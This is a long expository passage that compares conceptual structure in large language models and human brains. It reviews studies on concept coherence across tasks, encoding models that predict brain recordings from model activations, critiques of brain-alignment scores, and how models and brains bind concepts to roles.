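If a person has a stable concept of a tortoise, it should affect their answers in much the same way whether they list its properties or compare it with a lizard. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 reptiles and amphibians and 15 tools. They used three tasks:

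1. List the properties of each thing, then judge which of all the listed properties apply to it.
2. Choose which of two things is more similar in meaning to a third.
3. Rate the similarity of two things from 1 to 7.

The team turned the results of each task into a map of the 30 things and calculated how much of the variation in distances on one map the other could account for:

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
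|---|---|---|
| Properties and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Properties and ratings | 84% | Less than 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | Less than 50% |

The human results agreed across the three tasks, even though Belgian students had listed the properties in Dutch years before American volunteers did the other two tasks in English. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a core of conceptual knowledge that changes little between tasks. GPT-3 may have no such core, because it computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text.

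The table may also show only that GPT-3 was bad at using a seven-point scale. Its map from property lists agreed with its map from choices as well as people's map from choices agreed with their map from ratings. GPT-3's ratings were the outlier, and they also matched people's ratings poorly, at 51%, while its property lists matched people's at 89%.

The human figures probably also overstate how well people's concepts cohere across tasks. Different people did each task, so the agreement is between group averages, and nobody measured whether one person's concepts cohere. The main pattern in the human maps was the division between reptiles and tools, and one obvious distinction like this can produce a lot of agreement, as the earlier example of 435 pairs showed.

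Xu's finding of a stable arrangement in Llama 3 70B is compatible with this result, because Xu's team varied only the examples that came before a single task. That doesn't establish whether Llama's similarity ratings would match its lists of properties. When Suresh's team had some models reason step by step, the models' maps became more like the human ones, but agreement between tasks improved for only some of those models.

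### Why the answer depends on the probe

Researchers can check whether an open language model's behaviour matches its activations. Schiekiera's team did this for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17 million trials. No people took part, so the study is about how well each probe works.

In one task, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. The team repeated this until each noun had appeared with every other. In the second task, free association, the model saw one noun and produced five words that came to mind, and it did this 126 times for each noun. The team then calculated how well different sources matched the similarities in a model's own activations:

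| Source of similarities | Average correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText embeddings | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT embeddings | 0.11 |

By this measure, a model's free associations reveal no more about its activations than static embeddings from another system do. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the open-ended task. If a model answers "violin" with "bow", "string" and "orchestra", and "cello" with "music", "wood" and "concert", the answers don't overlap, even though the instruments are very similar. Forced choice avoids this by making the model compare every noun with the same set of alternatives.

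The activations also depend on the text in which the noun appears. Their correlation with forced choices was 0.46 when the noun appeared in the instructions for that task, but 0.35 when the team averaged its activations over 50 ordinary sentences. Such an average mixes different senses of a word and different topics.

Even a model's own choices correlate only moderately with its activations, so a weak match between human ratings and a model's vectors, like the one Shani's team found, may be partly due to the probe. However, 0.43 is not a ceiling for other studies, because they use different words and measures.

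Du's team found a similar gap when they compared each model's choices with its activations for 48 objects. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL 7B, which can process images. Qwen's choices matched people's similarity judgements much better than its activations did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.42. But those activations came from the part of Qwen that processes images, before its language layers, so they didn't include much of the processing behind its choices. Llama's choices and activations matched people's judgements about equally well, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.49.

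A model can also represent a distinction that barely affects the overall distance between its activations. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, averaged the final-layer activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, over each sentence in several sets. Sentences about computer science were about 1.4 times as far from sentences about Shakespeare as from one another. For hateful and non-hateful tweets about an election, the ratio was 1.01, so by this measure the model hardly separated them. But if hatefulness were a single direction in the model's 2,880-dimensional activation space, it would barely change the distance between two tweets, and a classifier trained to find that direction might still detect it. The two sets of activations were spread out slightly differently, which would be unlikely if the model treated the tweets exactly alike.

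### Whether stronger models would do better

Most of this evidence comes from models that are small or old by the standards of 2026. Suresh's team tested GPT-3 and two models from Google's FLAN family. Du's main results are from GPT-3.5 and the first version of Gemini Pro Vision. Du's team also tried GPT-4, but the cost limited them to 2,171 choices. Notable differences from people remained.

*Human and machine perception of material similarities* tested the more recent GPT-4o on pictures of one shape in 32 materials. The model's odd-one-out choices agreed with people's 47% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This narrow, visual test reveals little about concepts in general.

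Outside researchers also can't read the activations of commercial models, and Shani and colleagues say they left out GPT-5 and Claude for this reason. Forced choice requires only a model's answers, so researchers could use it on any chatbot. Schiekiera's results suggest that those answers would also reveal something about the activations.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, 2025) concludes that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure how closely models align with people. A model could therefore improve a great deal at mathematics or programming without its concepts becoming any more like ours.

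## Whether model activity predicts brain activity

Someone's choice of the odd one out is only the end result of what happened in their brain. To compare a language model with the brain activity itself, researchers usually use an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the language model's activations. Huth and colleagues used the same kind of regression to map meaning across the cortex, but they predicted brain activity from static embeddings instead.

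### How an encoding model works

In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?*, Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino (2026) followed a fairly standard procedure, using fMRI data from seven Japanese speakers who chatted in the scanner about subjects such as their families.

1. The team split the transcript into one-second pieces and gave each piece to a language model, together with up to 32 seconds of the conversation before it.
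2. They recorded the last token's activation at one of the model's layers.
3. For each voxel, they fitted weights that predicted its activity from the activations 2 to 9 seconds earlier, because blood oxygen responds slowly.
4. Each person had taken part in three sessions. The team fitted the weights to two of them and used those weights to predict activity in the third.
5. They calculated the correlation between predicted and actual activity in the third session.
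6. To find out how high a correlation could arise by chance, they shuffled 20-second blocks of the test data 1,000 times and recalculated it.

Of all the model's layers, the middle ones predicted brain activity best, as in most such studies. Predictions improved when the model received more of the conversation.

Like Huth's team, they chose the weights by ridge regression, which penalises large ones. Leaving out the delays, the best weight for an activation with only one number would be

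*w* = Σ (*x* × *y*) / (Σ *x*² + λ)

where *x* is that number, *y* is the voxel's actual activity and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the number is −1, 0 and 1 at three moments, and the voxel's activity is −2, 1 and 1. Without a penalty, the weight is 3/2 = 1.5. If λ is 1, it shrinks to 3/3 = 1. The smaller weight fits these three moments less well, but it will often predict new ones better, because part of the voxel's activity was noise. Researchers choose λ using only the data for fitting, so that the test stays fair.

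### What a score means

Much of a brain recording has nothing to do with the words a person hears. Suppose the words account for 16% of the variance in a voxel's activity, and the rest comes from the scanner, the person's heartbeat and stray thoughts. Even a perfect model could predict only that 16%, so its correlation with the recording would be √0.16 = 0.4. This is the noise ceiling. If an encoding model reaches a correlation of 0.2, researchers can report the result in four ways:

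| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | – | 0.2 |
| Share of all variance | 0.2² | 4% |
| Share of the noise ceiling | 0.2 / 0.4 | 50% |
| Share of the explainable variance | 0.2² / 0.4² | 25% |

All four are correct, but a reader who sees only "50%" will get a very different impression from one who sees only "4%".

The ceiling is also an estimate. Researchers can present the same sentences several times and measure how consistent the responses are. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* (2022), Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King instead predicted each person's responses from other people's responses to the same sentences. This second kind of estimate can be too low because it leaves out responses peculiar to one person. If researchers put the ceiling at 0.25 when it is really 0.4, the correlation of 0.2 would appear to be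 80% of the ceiling instead of 50%.

Averaging over the brain can hide differences too. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes models specialised for different cognitive domains. Each predicted activity best in the brain system for its own domain, but specialisation hardly changed the overall score.

### The studies that started the debate

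In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, predicted the recordings best and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one set. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, which the team took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) added evidence from implanted electrodes. Listeners' brains showed signs of predicting words before hearing them, and responded more strongly to surprising words.

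*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) still repeats the claim that the strongest models explain close to 100% of the explainable variance. Even if that were right, the figure would cover only the part of the recording under the estimated ceiling. Work after Schrimpf's study has also cast doubt on how the team tested the models.

### Deeper layers and later responses

A language model computes its layers in order, and the brain's response to a word unfolds over several hundred milliseconds. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, tested whether the two sequences match. Nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each electrode, the team fitted a separate encoding model for each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers at each of 161 moments, from two seconds before each word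 began to two seconds after. They then identified when each layer best predicted the electrode's activity.

| Region | Electrodes | Correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex | 28 | No clear relation |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
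| Temporal pole, the tip of the anterior temporal lobe | 6 | 0.93 |

In the last three regions, deeper layers matched later activity. The figures are for the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly. The team found the same pattern in the inferior frontal gyrus with Llama 2. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent observations. A high correlation also shows only that the order is regular, and the time differences may be small. The team published an author correction in April 2026.

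Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, extended the test to 22 models, using MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They ran the regression in reverse, predicting the models' activations from brain activity, and tested nine layers of each model. When they averaged the timing over nine models, its correlation with depth was 0.99. GPT-2 XL had the lowest correlation of the nine, 0.85. Mamba, whose design differs from that of most language models, also showed the pattern.

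The correlation was higher for larger models and with more context. In the Pythia family, whose models differ only in size, it rose from 0.44 for a model with 14 million parameters to 0.96 for one with 12 billion. For a small Llama model, it rose from 0.19 when the model received each word alone to 0.93 when the model also received up to 1,000 words of context.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and models follow a similar computational path. But the models' deeper layers also carry more information about the next word, which a listener hears a few hundred milliseconds later. That could produce the same order even if the brain's steps were quite different. It would also fit their finding that the pattern was much weaker in BERT and RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. The team found the pattern for surprising words as well as expected ones,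 but they sorted words by how predictable each word was, whereas this explanation depends on the word that follows.

Lei, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Think like the Brain?*, looked at where in the brain activity matches the models' layers, rather than when. Using whole sentences, they compared 14 publicly available models with fMRI recordings of people following a story. Better-performing models had a layer hierarchy more like the brain's, especially for more abstract levels of meaning.

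### Prediction across languages

If an encoding model captures meaning rather than the sounds or spellings of words, it should also work for people who speak another language. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, tested this with speakers of English, Chinese and French who heard the same story in their own language. Encoding models fitted to speakers of one language predicted activity in speakers of the others, both in language areas and in the default-mode network, a set of regions also active when people daydream or remember.

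In November 2026 Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues published a much larger test, covering 21 languages, in *Nature Neuroscience*. They used multilingual language models, which represent sentences from many languages in a single numerical code (Veerakone, *Many languages, one common neural code*, 2026). They combined existing recordings for 12 languages with new fMRI data for nine (Frontier, *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, 2026). They found that encoding models trained on some languages could predict activity in the language network for other languages without further training.

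Suppose researchers fit weights that predict the brain responses of Korean and Turkish speakers from a multilingual model's activity, then use those weights to predict the responses of Lithuanian speakers. The prediction can succeed only if the same directions in the model correspond to similar brain activity in all three groups. Cross-language prediction is therefore some of the best evidence that encoding models can capture meaning. It isn't proof, because a regression could also transfer if it had learned how the brain responds to fast speech or to the start of a story, which need not depend on the language.

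### Sentences that raise or lower activity

In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used an encoding model to change brain activity. They recorded people's brain responses to 1,000 varied sentences and fitted a model based on GPT-2 XL to predict how strongly the language network would respond to each one. They then used the model to find new sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses. When new participants read these sentences, their language networks responded as predicted. The strength of the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed the sentence was.

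This is a harder test than predicting existing recordings, because the sentences were chosen to be extreme and the participants were new. But the encoding model predicted only the strength of the response. A sentence about dogs and a sentence about tax law could produce equally strong responses, so the experiment shows little about how the brain represents either subject.

### Passages, word position and speed

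Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the three datasets that Schrimpf's team had used. They first object that in one dataset, for which people had read short passages, Schrimpf's team let sentences from the same passage appear in both the fitting and test data.

Brain activity drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to language. Suppose a reader is alert during a passage about dogs and drowsy during one about beekeeping, so that a voxel's activity averages 6 in the first and 2 in the second. A regression fitted to half the sentences from each passage could predict the voxel's activity for the other half fairly well using only information about which passage each sentence came from.

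Hadidi's team built a model that only gave sentences from the same passage similar vectors and sentences from different passages unrelated ones. In all three datasets, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When the team held out whole passages or stories for testing, the simple model's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero. Among models that take context into account, those that predicted words better no longer predicted brain activity better.

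The second objection applies even when researchers hold out whole passages. The team tested how much of GPT-2 XL's success simple variables could account for, such as a word's position in the text and the number of words per second:

share accounted for = 1 − (*V*both − *V*simple) / *V*model

Each *V* is the share of variance that a regression explains. If GPT-2 XL explains 5%, the simple variables 4.5% and the two together 5.5%, then GPT-2 XL adds only one percentage point. The simple variables account for 1 − 1/5 = 80% of what it explains. The real results were similar:

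| Recordings | Simple variables | Share of GPT-2 XL's result they account for | Where GPT-2 XL added a significant amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading passages | Position, word rate and static embeddings | Over 85% | About 3.4% of voxels |
| Implanted electrodes, 5 people reading sentences | Position and word rate | Over 80% | About 4.7% of electrodes |
| fMRI, 5 people listening to stories | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% | No region |

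In 2024, Feghhi, Hadidi and Song reported a similar result for the passages. Once they gave each pronoun the embedding of the noun it stood for, sentence length, position and static embeddings explained most of the trained models' scores. Word senses and sentence structure added a little. Jia also found that controls could explain apparent matches between models and brains in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026).

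Static embeddings count as a simple variable here, but they carry word meaning, so a score they explain could still reflect shared knowledge of what words mean. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* concluded that word meaning produces most of the score. If so, a model could score well without representing who bit whom. But Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what static embeddings explained in the passage data. They argue that word meaning cannot be separated from the simpler variables in this dataset.

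They also limit their conclusions to these three datasets. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had split neighbouring moments between the fitting and test data. A variable that counts a word's position may also partly track understanding, because activity in many of the electrodes rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that are better at predicting words are also better at predicting brain activity.

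Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues partly answer the criticism in *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* (2024). They recorded from 81 electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus of three patients and used each of 1,100 different words only once. The regression still predicted activity when they tested it on continuous stretches of the podcast that contained none of the words used for fitting, and contextual embeddings from GPT-2 did better than static ones. They found no significant match in a neighbouring region not thought to be directly involved in understanding language.

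The team also replaced the embedding of each test word with that of the most similar word in the fitting data, for example "monkey" with "baboon". The predictions got worse, so they had depended on more than the general topic. But the contextual embedding of "baboon" would also have reflected the different part of the podcast it came from, so the test doesn't isolate the meaning of the word.

Experiments that alter the models also suggest that brain scores reflect more than length and position. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting words. These models did substantially worse than matched ones on a set of over 200 tasks covering meaning, grammar and reasoning. If brain scores reflected only length and position, this training should have hurt performance less. *Divergences between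 Language Models and Human Brains* reports that GPT-2 XL was poor at predicting brain responses involving social, emotional or physical knowledge, but predicted them better after further training on those subjects.

Hadidi's objections seem decisive against the original claim of 100% and against using those three datasets to decide which models are most like the brain. They are much weaker against studies that used long recordings and kept neighbouring moments together.

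### Scores from untrained networks

Schrimpf's team also found that models with random weights predicted brain activity surprisingly well. They suggested that the design of these models might make them brain-like even before training. A sceptic could instead conclude that if a network can get such a score without any knowledge, the score is not evidence about concepts.

Hadidi and colleagues found a simpler explanation in position and word rate, which accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained in each dataset. Adding the network to those variables produced no significant improvement anywhere. An untrained network's activations still vary with the length and position of the text, which would be enough to produce such a score.

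Training makes a clear difference in other data. In Raugel's study, untrained models matched brain activity very poorly, and their layers did not follow the order of the brain's responses. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, in *From Language to Cognition* (2025), followed models of eight sizes through 34 training checkpoints. The models' match with the brain's language network tracked their knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their ability to use language for things like reasoning. This fits the evidence from aphasia that the language network is largely separate from general knowledge. It also suggests that a close match with this network may reflect grammar more than concepts.

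### How much of an activation is needed

An activation can contain thousands of numbers, so a regression might predict brain activity only because it has so many inputs. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) still found correlations between models and brains after reducing the number of dimensions.

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured how few dimensions of a model's activations are needed to predict brain activity as well as the full set does. They found the directions in activation space that best predicted activity at all the recording sites together, discarded the rest, and fitted the regression again. In three datasets, 1% to 3% of the original number of dimensions was enough. For GPT-2 XL, whose activations contain 1,600 numbers, that would be 16 to 48 directions.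 When they instead kept the directions along which the activations varied most, they generally needed hundreds.

Directions found without a participant's data usually predicted that participant's activity almost as efficiently as directions found with it. They carried over less well from one dataset to another, and directions found with fMRI and with implanted electrodes favoured different properties of the text.

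A match that rests on a small number of dimensions need not be trivial, since Du's team could predict most of people's odd-one-out choices from 66. But this result means that most of what a model represents may play no part in its brain score. Paris and Finn suggest that the number is small because the recordings may be too coarse to show more, or because the models may lack some of the information in the brain's activity. They could also estimate the loudness of the speech from the selected directions, although the models had received only a transcript. Some property of the words must correlate with loudness, and the regression may have used it for that reason.

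Ridge regression also cannot show whether the individual numbers in an activation correspond to anything in the brain, because rotating the whole activation space would replace each number with a mixture of the old ones without changing the score. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) used a measure that is sensitive to individual numbers and found that random rotation lowered the average match for 12 models by about 17% in one experiment and 27% in another. The individual numbers therefore matter a little, but most of the match, which was already weak, does not depend on them.

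### Which models researchers have tested

Encoding models require activations, so most of these studies also use open models, many of them small or several years old:

| Study | People | Recordings | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, 2025 | 9 | Implanted electrodes | GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 |
| Raugel and colleagues | 3 | MEG | 22, with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Hadidi and colleagues | 20 | fMRI and implanted electrodes | 44, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 |
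| Nakagi and colleagues | 7 | fMRI | 3, with 8 to 21 billion parameters |
| Paris and Finn | 20 | fMRI and implanted electrodes | 5, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B |

Newer models do not necessarily match the brain better. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* supports a benefit of size, but Raugel's team found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did little better than one with 3 billion. AlKhamissi (2025) reports that brain scores rose with the ability to predict words during the first 2 billion tokens of training, and that the link then weakened.

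Scores may be levelling off because of limits in the recordings. If a scan contains only enough signal to pick out a few dozen directions, a model with much richer concepts has little room to score higher. Better recordings could then reveal differences between old and new models that current recordings miss, but nobody knows whether the newer models would be more or less like the brain.

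## How concepts combine into thoughts

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same three concepts but describe different events, so thought requires more than a store of concepts. If concepts are represented as vectors, the simplest way to combine them is to add them, but this loses the difference between the two sentences. Suppose "dog" is (3, 1), "man" is (1, 2) and "bit" is (0, 4). Both sentences add up to (4, 7), which doesn't show who bit whom. Researchers use the term "binding" for the assignment of concepts to roles, such as the biter and the bitten.

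### The generality constraint

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans made the ability to recombine concepts a condition for having them, which he called the generality constraint. Someone who can think that Rover is hungry must also be able to think that Rover has any other property they have a concept of, such as being old, and that any other individual they can think about is hungry. A person with concepts of five individuals and ten properties can therefore think 50 simple thoughts.

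Evans limited the constraint to combinations that make sense, so it doesn't require anyone to be able to think that Rover is divisible by three. The thermostat fails even this limited version. It can represent that its own room is warm, but not that the kitchen is warm or that the room is damp.

Evans described what a thinker must be able to do, but chose not to claim that thinkers manipulate symbols in their heads. Six years later, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thinking requires manipulating such symbols.

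### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn directed their 1988 argument at connectionists, who explain the mind with artificial neural networks:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the dog bit the man can also think that the man bit the dog.
2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A mind that joins symbols by rules, as a sentence joins words, would explain it. The same symbols and the same rule produce both thoughts.
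4. A connectionist network would not explain it. Its states for the two thoughts need not have any parts in common, so it could have one without the other.
5. So the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the sense that a network carries out the symbol system, as a silicon chip carries out a program.

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, challenged the fourth premise. He gave each role a vector too, multiplied every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector, and added up the results. Suppose the biter's role is (0.6, 0.8) and the bitten's is (0.8, −0.6):

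| | Biter × role | Bitten × role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | (1.8, 2.4, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6, 1.6, −1.2) | (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) |
| The man bit the dog | (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6) | (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6) | (3, −1, 2, 1) |

The sums now differ, and the network can recover the biter from either sum. For the first sentence, 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3 and 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 1, which gives (3, 1), the vector for "dog".

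Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the symbol for "dog" is not part of the sum, so it cannot cause anything. This objection is weak because a later stage of the network can recover "dog" from the sum with fixed weights and use it. They also objected that networks don't have to use Smolensky's scheme. That is true, but symbol systems don't have to be systematic either. A programmer could write a rule for dogs that bite men and leave out the one for men who bite dogs.

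If neither design guarantees systematicity, researchers have to test what networks learn. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice". Networks that had learned "jump" only by itself almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, on many small invented languages. It then combined new words about as systematically as people did. This shows that a network can learn to be systematic, but Lake and Baroni had designed the training to teach recombination, so it remains unclear from this result whether ordinary training on text is enough.

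In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) point out that rule-based systems worked for narrow, well-defined problems but could not handle how much natural language depends on context. This is a good reason to doubt that explicit rules are enough for language, but it is not evidence that the brain has no such rules.

### Why a pet fish is not a pet plus a fish

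Even without roles to assign, combining two concepts can be complicated. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is something like a trout. A typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Made-up figures for the share of each kind that has a property show why simple arithmetic fails:

| | Pets | Fish | Average | Product | Pet fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
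| Brightly coloured | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Furry | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplication correctly predicts that a pet fish has no fur, but neither method predicts its bright colours. People know about the colours because they have seen goldfish or can work out that someone who keeps a fish probably likes looking at it.

Jerry Fodor used cases like "pet fish" to argue that concepts can't be prototypes, because concepts combine and prototypes don't. Defenders of prototypes can reply that people first combine the two prototypes and then correct the result with what they know. This seems right for "pet fish", but it means that a concept's typical properties are only part of what people use when they combine it with another.

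Marco Ciapparelli and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations in the brain. They reanalysed fMRI data from 85 people in four earlier studies of two-word combinations, and compared brain activity with the vectors produced by several ways of combining the two words' vectors. In part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, the vectors produced by multiplying number by number matched the activity well, even when the task did not require people to think about meaning.

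But multiplication gives the same result in either order, so it cannot explain how people distinguish a house dog from a dog house. Either the brain does something more than multiply, or the scans were too coarse to pick up the difference.

### Who did what in the brain

Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene (2015) used fMRI to look for binding directly. People read pairs of sentences such as "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". A classifier could distinguish the two meanings using activity in one part of the left superior temporal cortex. In a second experiment, one area within this region carried information about the agent, which performs the action, and a neighbouring area carried information about the patient, which undergoes it. Frankland and Greene compare the two areas to computer registers, each of which can hold different contents at different times.

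Frankland and Greene also found that activity in the temporal region predicted how the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded to sentences such as one about a grandfather kicking a baby. This suggests that other parts of the brain use the information, but the evidence is correlational.

In 2020 they reported that the brain binds concepts in more than one way. The temporal region represented a woman as an agent whatever she was doing, whereas part of the prefrontal cortex represented her more narrowly, for example as someone who chases. The broader role is closer to what Evans's constraint requires, because it can apply to any action.

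Other evidence suggests that more of the brain is involved. Shain, Kean and colleagues, in *Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network*, found that the whole network responds to both grammar and meaning, contrary to the common view that separate regions handle them. *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* (2026) reports that single neurons across the frontal and temporal cortex encode linguistic information in combination, and do so better in the left hemisphere. Binding may not depend on language, since S.A. and P.R., the two men with global aphasia, could still tell from a drawing whether the police officer was arresting the criminal or the other way round.

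None of these findings explains how neurons attach a concept to a role. Desbordes, Lakretz and colleagues write in *Dimensionality and ramping* that the brain mechanisms that combine meanings are poorly understood.

### Binding vectors in language models

Researchers know more about binding in language models, because they can change activations. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts such as "Ann lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome." They found that the activations had roughly this form:

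activation for "Ann" ≈ vector for Ann + first binding vector for people

activation for "Paris" ≈ vector for Paris + first binding vector for places

"Ben" and "Rome" contain the second binding vectors. When someone asks where Ann lives, the model finds the place whose binding vector corresponds to hers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the binding vectors of Ann and Ben without changing anything else. The models then answered that Ann lives in Rome. The same binding vectors also worked with other names and in other tasks, so they are not part of the concept of Ann or of Paris. They appeared in every sufficiently large model from the two families tested, Pythia and LLaMA.

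Changing the binding changed the answer, which is better evidence than any brain study provides. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn doubted that a network would have this form of reusable binding, which nobody designed.

Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger (2025) later studied longer lists in nine models. Finding an item by its position became unreliable in the middle of the list, and the models supplemented it with two other methods. One used the paired item, so that "pie" helped the model find the person who loves pie. The other used a direct pointer to the answer.

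Lists of facts are also simpler than sentences in which the same noun could fill either role. Joseph Denning and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of four models for sentences that kept or reversed the agent and the patient. Reversing the roles had little effect on the overall similarity of the activations but a large effect on people's similarity judgements. Some attention heads tracked who did what to whom, so the models can extract roles, but roles have less influence on their overall representation of a sentence. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, note that models handle sentence structure well but that it is unclear which of their units are responsible.

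### Sentences that share their words

Most comparisons of models with brain activity use natural stories, in which sentences with different structures usually also have different words. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* found that encoding models rely mostly on word meaning. Researchers who want to test for structure therefore need sentences that share words but differ in who does what.

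Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning*, wrote 108 such sentences. (This is James Fodor, not the philosopher.) The sentences form six groups of 18, and each group varies one starting sentence:

| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Starting sentence | The cameraman brought the equipment to the director. |
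| Substituted | The cameraman sold the equipment to the director. |
| Swapped | The director brought the cameraman to the equipment. |

Thirty people read every sentence, most of them four times, in a 7-tesla MRI scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most. The team used representational similarity analysis to compare the readers' brain activity with several models. The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs. In 918 of these pairs, both sentences come from the same group and share most of their words.

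One model averaged the static embeddings of a sentence's words. The transformer result is the average correlation for five transformers that each turn a sentence into a single vector. A third model represented each sentence as a graph of its meaning. The fourth, called VerbNet-CN, sorted the words into eight roles, such as agent, patient and location, and compared sentences role by role, agent with agent and patient with patient. It gave the verb the most weight, and time and place the least.

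On all 5,778 pairs, every model matched the language network to some extent, and the transformers did no better than the average of the words. The pairs that share words gave different results. The team also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the sentences were:

| | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
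| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Explicit roles | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked for ratings | – | 0.838 |

A negative correlation means that pairs with more similar representations in the model tended to produce less similar brain activity. The average of the words is almost identical for a swapped sentence and the original, but the brain activity was not. The transformers had the same flaw to a lesser degree. Models of grammar alone also matched the brain poorly, apparently because they were insensitive to which words filled which positions.

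Before the experiment, the team had predicted how the averaged-word, transformer and explicit-role models would rank. The correlations with brain activity were the same in the revised preprint, *When word order matters* (2025), and the final version. Some correlations with people's ratings changed, and the explicit-role model's lead over the transformers fell from about 0.06 to 0.02.

The effects are small. A correlation of 0.070 accounts for about half a per cent of the variation. Noise in the scans lowers all the correlations, though, and the difference between the transformers and the explicit-role model was highly significant. The sentences are also artificial and can describe unusual situations, such as bringing a cameraman to some equipment.

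A bigger problem is that people's ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data either. This may well be because, as Fodor and colleagues point out, the raters were different people from the readers in the scanner, and compared sentences side by side, while the readers saw one at a time. But if people's judgements of meaning don't match this measure of brain activity, a model's failure to match it is weak evidence that the model gets the meaning wrong.

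Part of the match may also be visual, because people read the sentences, and swapping words changes how a sentence looks. One reviewer of *When word order matters* noted that the structured models matched the visual cortex best, and that their match with other regions shrank when the team controlled for visual cortex activity. Fodor and colleagues replied that the models' ranking did not change under this control. The reviewer also objected that the team did not use the same similarity measure for every model.

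GPT-4, a transformer, produced ratings that matched people's more closely than any other method's did. The team had also used GPT-4 to assign the roles in the explicit-role model, so a transformer supplied the information that the transformers' sentence vectors seemed to lack. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers represent roles, and claim only that transformers do not build those roles into a representation of the whole sentence as the brain does.

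Even that claim may depend on how researchers obtain the sentence vector. For some models, including ERNIE 2.0, the team averaged the activations of all the tokens. Suppose a model represents roles by adding a vector to each word, much as Feng and Steinhardt found for people and places:

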